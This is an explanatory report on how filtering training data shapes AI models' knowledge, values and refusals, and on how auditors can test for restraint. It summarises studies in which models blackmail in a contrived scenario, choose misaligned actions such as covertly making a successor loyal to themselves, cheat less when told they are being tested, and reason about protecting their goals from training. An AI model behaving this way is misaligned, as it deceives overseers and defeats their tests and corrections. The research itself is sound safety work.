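The filter's misses explain only part of the 16.6%. When the team removed every image that any of four classifiers had flagged, the rate fell only to 13.6%. Most experiments used synthetic images, but training on filtered real ones gave a higher rate, 23.1%. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the model combines safe elements into unsafe scenes. For example, a model that can draw people, knives and red liquid can draw most of a violent picture. Their results by category fit this explanation. Nudity and sexual content depended strongly on the share of unsafe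 training images, while self-harm and hateful scenes showed no clear relation to it.

The model was also indirectly exposed to data outside the filtered collection. Its text encoder, a separate network that interprets the prompt, had learned from other data. Replacing that encoder with one trained to avoid unsafe concepts lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%. During training, the model received feedback from existing vision networks, which had learned from images that the team did not select. The 0% figure therefore applies only to the image collection, not to everything that shaped the model.

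Friedrich and colleagues then trained the models further on a small set of attractive images that all four classifiers had labeled safe. The unsafe rate rose in every model. In the one trained on no unsafe images, it went from 16.6% to 25.3%. That model remained the safest, but its lead over the most contaminated one shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9. The team suggests that the rate rose because the extra training made the models more capable and their pictures more realistic. Some of the increase could come from clearer pictures of scenes the models were already generating.

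The protein study found a similar effect. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered model stayed behind. Harmless training can evidently restore abilities that depend on general skill, even though training on Wikipedia did not restore specific biological facts in *Deep Ignorance*. An auditor should therefore test the base model and repeat the test after post-training.

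### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

A filter can remove every statement of a fact and still leave evidence for it. Treutlein and colleagues studied this in *Connecting the Dots*, where GPT-3.5 identified Paris from its distances to other cities. In each experiment, they chose a hidden fact and trained a model on many examples that depended on the fact without stating it. The model then had to answer direct questions about the fact without seeing examples in the prompt or writing out its reasoning.

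GPT-3.5 named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time when there were five cities and about 5,000 examples for each. In another experiment, it was shown inputs and outputs of functions with meaningless names. It could often write out a simple function such as "add 14", but did worse on more complex ones.

In a third experiment, each training example reported individual flips of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models were poor at naming the bias, but for 22 of 24 trained copies of GPT-3.5, the probabilities they gave to the two answers were enough to identify the right one. These 22 copies had therefore combined evidence from more than a hundred examples, none of which a filter would flag.

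Putting the hints in the prompt worked less well than training on them. GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the city and coin tasks when given up to 200 examples in the prompt. So if a model fails to answer from hints in a prompt, an auditor can't conclude that it would learn nothing from training on them.

There are good reasons to doubt that this happens often with dangerous knowledge. The hints in these experiments were plentiful, uniform and, in most tasks, attached to one label such as "City 50337". In a real corpus they would be rare and mixed with irrelevant text. When the researchers removed the labels in one task, the models did poorly, though better than chance. *Connecting the Dots* concluded that models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake. But GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, and today's models are far more capable than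 either.

Hints can also reach a model at different stages of training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies how models use facts from earlier training to interpret examples from later training. A search of the pretraining corpus alone could miss the later examples.

The 2024 experiments also didn't let the models reason in writing, which many current models do at length before answering. A model that knows enough general biology might derive a missing fact this way. To check, an auditor can ask about harmless facts from the filtered subject, including some that follow from science the filter kept and some that are arbitrary, such as the name of a laboratory strain. If the model gets only the first kind right, it is probably inferring them, but if it also knows the arbitrary ones, leakage is more likely.

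## How missing data shapes values and refusals

A filtered model can regain missing knowledge by several routes, so an auditor also needs to know how it would behave if it did. An ordinary safety test may not help. Suppose an auditor asks a model a thousand times to help make a virus more dangerous, and it never gives any useful help. There is a simple argument for not being reassured:

1. The model did no harm in the test.
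2. The harm requires knowledge that the model lacks.
3. The result is therefore no evidence of what the model would do if it had the knowledge.

The argument is strongest when the test counts only successful harm. A model that knows no virology can still try to help and give a useless answer, or it can decline, and the difference is informative. An auditor should therefore score attempts as well as successes. But a model also needs some knowledge to make an attempt, because it has to recognise that there is something harmful it could do. If it can't act without recognising the opportunity, then

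chance of harm = chance of recognising the opportunity × chance of acting on it once recognised.

When the first factor is close to zero, the model looks safe whatever the second factor is. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) describes a contrived scenario in which a model has the chance to blackmail someone. An automated grader reads the model's written reasoning to see whether it noticed the chance. After its first stage of post-training, Olmo 3 hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it also hardly ever noticed the opportunity. The researchers think it was probably not capable enough to notice it.

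Low recognition also reduces the evidence a test provides. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 trials but recognises the opportunity to cause harm in only 20. By the rule of three, its overall rate of harm is probably below 0.3%, which is useful to know if the model never changes. But only those 20 trials tested what it does when it sees the opportunity, and they are consistent with a harm rate of up to 14%.

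### Removing skills and removing examples of conduct

A filter that removes instructions for growing a virus leaves the model less capable, because those instructions teach a skill. Removing a story about a computer that deceives its crew, which describes conduct, may instead change how the model uses its remaining abilities.

A base model predicts how a text will continue. When a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", it predicts what an AI assistant would do, based on the many descriptions of AI in its training data, including science fiction, news and research papers. If most of the AI systems in those texts lie or seize power, the model may predict that the character it is playing will do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means pursuing goals that conflict with what the developers intended.

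Some documents both teach a skill and describe conduct. A detailed account of an AI system evading its monitors, for example, depicts bad behaviour and explains how to do it. If filtering out such documents changes how a model behaves on that subject, an auditor will have trouble telling whether the cause was the missing instructions or the missing depiction of the behaviour.

### Alignment Pretraining

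In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of whether text about AI affects a model's behavior. Their baseline was the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter pretrained model from *Deep Ignorance*. The other models were the same size and had about the same amount of training.

To make the filtered model, the team used a two-part blocklist. One part matched general discussion of AI, and the other matched negative descriptions of intelligent non-human characters, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents. The team replaced these with repeated documents from the rest of the corpus, so both models trained on the same amount of text.

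Two more models trained on a mix of unfiltered text and about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories. In one model's documents, AI systems in high-stakes situations chose a misaligned action. In the other's, they chose an aligned action, often after considering the alternative, and the text explained why.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or, while appearing to comply, make it loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts. The team wrote no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions, so these test whether the effect extends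 to new situations.

The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt.

| Training text | Article questions | Held-out textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned examples | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned examples | 9% | 6% |
| Filtered, plus aligned examples | 4% | 4% |

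Adding good examples made a much larger difference than filtering did, even with all the text about misaligned AI still in the corpus. The model also improved on held-out questions, which suggests that it learned something broader than the answers to particular scenarios. But a single model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so the held-out set is a fairly weak test of generalisation.

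Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction with kindly AI characters, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a loyal AI companion. This worked much less well than adding documents about AI systems facing the same sort of decision as in the test. They suggest that too much of the fiction is plot and scenery, or that a small model can't apply a lesson from a gentle story to a decision about its own shutdown. The models hardly differed on a test of general personality traits such as extraversion.

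Documents added late in training can affect a base model more than similar documents spread throughout. When the aligned documents appeared only in an extra 1 billion tokens at the end of training, the base model chose the misaligned action 0.9% of the time on the article questions. Misaligned documents added at the same point raised the rate to 74% on those questions and 68% on the held-out questions.

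Post-training reduced the advantage of the aligned examples but did not eliminate it. The team gave the models identical post-training, first on 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 about safety, and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions and the model with aligned examples on 9%. The model with aligned examples also did better than the filtered one.

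Surprisingly, post-training made the model trained on aligned examples slightly worse, perhaps because the safety conversations dealt mainly with misuse by users and not with deception or power-seeking by the AI. It was also surprising that the model trained on extra misaligned examples ended up better behaved than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

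### Better dispositions or less understanding?

The filtered model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. This could mean that the filtered model had better dispositions. Poorer understanding of the scenarios could not explain the drop by itself, because a model that understood nothing and guessed would choose the misaligned action about 50% of the time.

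Part of the gap may come from a preference for whichever option came first. Tice and colleagues presented every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest order preference. If a model picks the first option regardless of content on a share *b* of questions, and otherwise chooses the misaligned action with probability *m*, its score is 0.5*b* + (1 − *b*)*m*. For most prompts, the models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. A rate of 60% corresponds to *b* = 0.2, which would raise a score of 31% to only about 35%, so order preference probably explains some of the gap but not most of it.

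A subtler lack of understanding is harder to rule out. The filtered model was trained on almost no text about AI systems in high-stakes situations, and Tice and colleagues think it probably lacked information about what makes the harmful choices tempting. It may have chosen the option that would sound better in a text about people, where honest employees are usually portrayed more favorably than scheming ones. This is a real change in its answers, but someone could undo it by explaining to the model why an AI system might resist shutdown.

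The team's personality results support this doubt. On questions about manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness, the filtered model scored worse than the unfiltered one and closer to chance. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor understanding of how an AI system should behave. If filtering had given the model generally better dispositions, it should have improved on these questions too.

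An auditor could test understanding directly by asking the model which of the two actions would help an AI system keep its own goals, without asking what the model itself would do. If the model answers correctly and still chooses the other action, its choice shows a preference. The choice is much weaker evidence of a preference if the model can't tell which action would help.

The blocklist flags nearly a tenth of the web, so it must have removed a lot of text unrelated to how AI systems behave. Removing that text could partly explain the effect, because the main comparison doesn't include a model with the same amount of text removed at random. The team also had the resources for only one training run per model, and the results may vary between runs.

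### Whether a model must know harm to refuse it

Even if a filter removes all text on a harmful subject, the developer still wants the model to respond sensibly to questions about it. Studies of toxic text suggest that filtering makes this harder. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on less toxic text wrote less of it but were also worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford report that Li and colleagues (2025) and Maini and colleagues (2025) likewise found that removing toxic text makes it harder to train a model to handle toxic requests properly. The suggested reason is that a model needs examples of bad text to form a clear internal representation of it, which later training can use.

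Rathi and Radford expected the same problem with medicine but found something different. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse common health questions in one sentence and to respond normally to general instructions. They repeated the training three times with different random choices and tested the models on new examples of both.

| Pretraining | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of general instructions |
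| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical tokens replaced by a placeholder | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Medical tokens readable but not learned (loss masking) | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Medical documents removed | Only slightly more than for general instructions | Nearly as many as for health questions |

The first model learned the refusals better than the unfiltered model, even though it knew far less medicine. But the advantage was specific to that kind of filter. The model trained without medical documents could not separate the two kinds of request well and refused many ordinary requests.

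Rathi and Radford attribute the difference from the toxicity studies to what each model has to recognise. To refuse health questions, a model only has to detect words it has hardly been trained on. Toxicity depends on how people use words, and a model trained without toxic text has still been trained on nearly all the words in an insult, so it can't identify the insult by detecting unfamiliar words.

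One test of this explanation used simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity. The classifiers could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the difference shrank as models grew. But the filtered models did worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, which suggests that their internal activity marked subjects as unfamiliar without separating them well from each other.

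This limitation is serious for hazardous biology, where a developer usually wants a model to refuse questions about enhancing a virus but answer questions about vaccination. If a filter has removed most of virology, the model may be unable to tell these questions apart and so refuse both or answer both. A narrow filter that leaves ordinary virology in the corpus should make the distinction easier, though Rathi and Radford did not test one.

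Many kinds of misaligned conduct, like toxicity but unlike medicine, are hard to identify by vocabulary alone. A plan to mislead an overseer may contain no unusual words, so a model has to understand what the words are being used for to recognise it. This may be why adding examples of good conduct worked much better than filtering in *Alignment Pretraining*.

Refusals that depend on a subject being unfamiliar are also fragile. If someone later trains the model on medical papers, the refusals might disappear. A developer could check this by restoring the missing knowledge and asking the health questions again. The developer could also ask about harmless subjects the model has never read about, such as an obscure board game. If the model refuses those too, it has learned to avoid unfamiliar subjects in general.

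### Traits that survive filtering

Developers can also filter the data for post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns from example answers, often written by another model called the teacher. According to Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), most of the safety-related traits in the company's Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, not from reinforcement learning. The company does not extend this claim to other developers' models. One obvious way to try to remove a bad trait is to delete the example answers that display it.

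Google DeepMind's researchers report that this works surprisingly poorly. They studied three traits that Gemini has after SFT:

- It expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.
- It doubts that the year is really 2026 when asked to summarise documents from that year.
- It resorts to blackmail in the contrived scenario.

They list seven possible reasons why a trait might survive filtering:

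- Mild examples of the trait get past the filter and teach the stronger form.
- The teacher passes on the trait through unrelated text. This is called subliminal learning, and it occurs when the teacher and the student started from the same initial weights.
- The model read about a character called Gemini in pretraining, and any hint that it is Gemini brings back that character's other traits.
- The remaining answers still suggest an assistant with the trait, even though none of them displays it.
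- The training questions don't show how to behave in the test situation, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining.
- Certain questions distort what the model learns, however good the answers are.
- Pretraining fixed the trait so firmly that no SFT data would remove it.

To narrow these down, the team trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 questions from Olmo 3's SFT data, changing only which model had written the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, the trained model showed both date confusion and blackmail. When it trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from two other companies' models, it showed neither. Both traits therefore depended largely on the answers, which counts against the last explanation for them. Distress, by contrast, fell when the questions changed, and it made little difference which model wrote the answers.

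The team then looked for the answers responsible. They identified 734 questions where an answer mentioned a date, and 540 where an answer involved role-play. The first group turned out to matter for date confusion and the second for blackmail, with the same pattern in each case:

| Answers in the matching group | Answers to all other questions | Trait after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
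| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| Deleted, along with the questions | Gemini's | Present |

Replacing about 5% to 7% of Gemini's answers removed the model's tendency to blackmail, but deleting the same answers had almost no effect, apparently because the model learned how to behave from the rest. The researchers think Gemini blackmails mainly because it tends to play roles, which it also does in many harmless answers that no blackmail filter would catch.

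These results count against subliminal learning as the explanation, because the traits passed from one model to the other even though Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. The team has not established which remaining explanation is correct. Date confusion rose steadily as the share of Gemini answers increased, which is weak evidence that the model was inferring a character from the answers as a whole. But mild examples that escaped the filter could produce the same pattern.

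Even a true claim that a developer removed every example of some bad behaviour may therefore tell an auditor little about whether the model will behave that way. As in *Alignment Pretraining*, examples of the desired behaviour had more effect than deleting examples of the bad behaviour. An auditor reading the record of a post-training filter should ask what the developer put in place of the removed answers and which model wrote the remaining ones.

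### Hiding the test from the model

The argument from lack of knowledge concerns a model without the information it would need to do harm. Too much information about the test creates a different problem, because a model that can detect that it is being tested may behave well only during the test.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which the author calls very tentative, that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it.

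Anthropic examined what its models represent internally during safety audits. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let that affect a substantive choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema complains that the company gives little idea of whether this awareness made the models' behaviour better or worse, or by how much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

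In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (2026), Cam Tice, who also led *Alignment Pretraining*, proposes that developers filter the pretraining data of potentially dangerous models to remove information about specific training environments, tests and oversight methods. The filtering is meant to make it less useful for a model to reason about how its developers will score or train it, and to preserve for a while the ability to catch a misaligned model. Tice is confident that this would help somewhat, but says the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and wants more experiments before making formal recommendations.

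Such a filter seems feasible. Tice's LessWrong page summarises an experiment in which models pretrained without information about subverting safeguards had much less knowledge of the subject but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. That result doesn't show that the models behave any differently in tests.

A pretraining filter is less certain to stop models from reasoning about their own training. One case that prompted the proposal comes from Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. They noticed that, in settings that never mentioned training, GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely later. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals its developers would approve of, but a misaligned model could use the same reasoning to protect bad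 ones. Their best guess is that the habit developed during reinforcement learning. If so, it could develop even if a filter kept the model from learning details about its training.

A pretraining filter also cannot hide what is in the prompt. Fable 5.2's prompt stated that it was in a benchmark. Even without such a statement, a capable model may notice that a scenario is too neat to be real.

The most obvious drawback of the proposal is that it could make developers less open. Outsiders find mistakes in safety tests because developers publish them. In principle, a filter lets developers keep publishing while leaving the details out of the corpus, which is better than secrecy. But a model with a search tool could read the published details, just as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer from an abstract in the prompt. A developer who wanted to preserve the gap in the model's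 knowledge would then have a reason to publish less, and the public would lose a way to check the developer's claims. The filtered model would also be worse at helping safety researchers design tests, or at explaining to a policymaker how companies test their systems.

How much the gap compromises honesty depends on how the developer handles it. Leaving a document out of the corpus is not a lie, but adding false documents about oversight or telling a model that a test is real use would be. A model with the gap might also invent an answer when a user asks how AI companies monitor their systems. A developer could reduce both problems by telling the model that it will undergo tests and that its training data omits the details. This would preserve most of the benefit, because the proposal is to withhold details of specific tests, not the fact that tests exist.

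Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model reliably did so, developers would not need to withhold details of the tests from its pretraining data. But this consistency is hard to verify, because the model might recognise any test of it. Withholding the details could make those tests more informative, though only about a model that still lacks that information when people use it.

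### Testing for restraint

An auditor who suspects that a model behaves well only because it lacks knowledge can supply that knowledge and check whether its behavior changes. The quickest way is to put the missing facts in the prompt. For a hazardous subject, the auditor can avoid dangerous text by inventing facts with the same structure, such as a fictional microbe and method of spreading it.

As a positive control, the auditor should first ask the model to use the same facts for something harmless, such as writing a safety notice. If the model writes the notice and also helps plan a release, its earlier good behaviour was at least partly due to lack of knowledge. If it writes the notice but refuses to help with the release, that is some evidence of restraint. But an unusual document about a dangerous microbe may make the model suspect a test, and a model that refuses to misuse invented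 facts might still misuse real ones. The test also can't show how the model would use knowledge absorbed in training, which it could combine more freely with its other knowledge.

Restoring the knowledge through further training addresses that last weakness. The auditor trains one copy of the model on the missing material and another on the same amount of unrelated text, then repeats the safety test on both. In each of two hypothetical outcomes, training on the missing material raises the score on harmless questions about the subject from 5% to 60%, so the knowledge has clearly returned.

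| | Harmful requests carried out before further training | After unrelated text | After the missing material |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0% | 2% | 38% |
| Model B | 0% | 2% | 3% |

Model B seems to have been restrained, because it gained the ability but hardly used it. Model A is harder to interpret. Its good behaviour may have depended on lacking knowledge of the subject, or the new text may have changed its dispositions. Tice and colleagues cite research showing that training a well-behaved model on a narrow set of unsafe examples can make it misbehave much more widely. The auditor can check for this by testing model A on harms unrelated to the restored subject. If its behaviour has worsened there too, the training probably changed more than its knowledge.

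Google DeepMind's experiments suggest that answers written by another model can pass on that model's traits along with the facts, so ordinary documents are safer than generated conversations for retraining a copy of the model on the filtered material. The auditor should run this test in a secure setting and delete the retrained copy afterwards, since it has the abilities that the filter was meant to prevent.

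When an auditor can't supply or restore the missing knowledge for legal or safety reasons, the best substitute is to test related subjects. If a filter removed weapons biology but left computer security intact, the auditor can check whether the model misuses its knowledge of security. Misuse there is a strong warning, because the filter gives no reason to expect the model to be more careful with biology. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because restraint may not carry over from one subject to another. *Alignment Pretraining* found that post-training against misuse did little to prevent power-seeking choices. The developer may also have trained the model specifically to refuse security requests.

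In all of these tests, the auditor should also measure how often the model notices the opportunity being tested. After Google DeepMind trained the pretrained Gemini on Olmo's answers, the resulting model noticed the opportunity for blackmail only slightly less often than the other versions did, but was the least likely to take it when it noticed. That is much better evidence of restraint than Olmo's own lack of blackmail. The measurement still depends on the model's written reasoning, and a model could notice an opportunity without writing it down.

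The last test compares the filtered model with an unfiltered twin that otherwise has the same design and post-training. If only the twin does harm, the filter caused the difference, though the comparison alone can't show whether it did so by removing knowledge or by changing dispositions. If neither does harm, the twin has shown restraint, because it had the knowledge to do harm. The filtered model may not share that restraint, since it had less knowledge of the subject during post-training.

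Twins are expensive to train. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $80,000 at the $4 an hour that the protein study assumed, and a twin of a leading commercial model would cost far more. But where a pair already exists, an auditor can combine the comparison with the first test by giving both models the missing information. Tice and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so an auditor could show both the same neutral explanation of why an AI system might want to avoid shutdown, then ask the questions again. If the filtered model's rate of misaligned choices rose from 31% to the unfiltered model's level, its better score had depended on not knowing those reasons. If the rate stayed well below that level, the filter had probably changed what the model was inclined to do.
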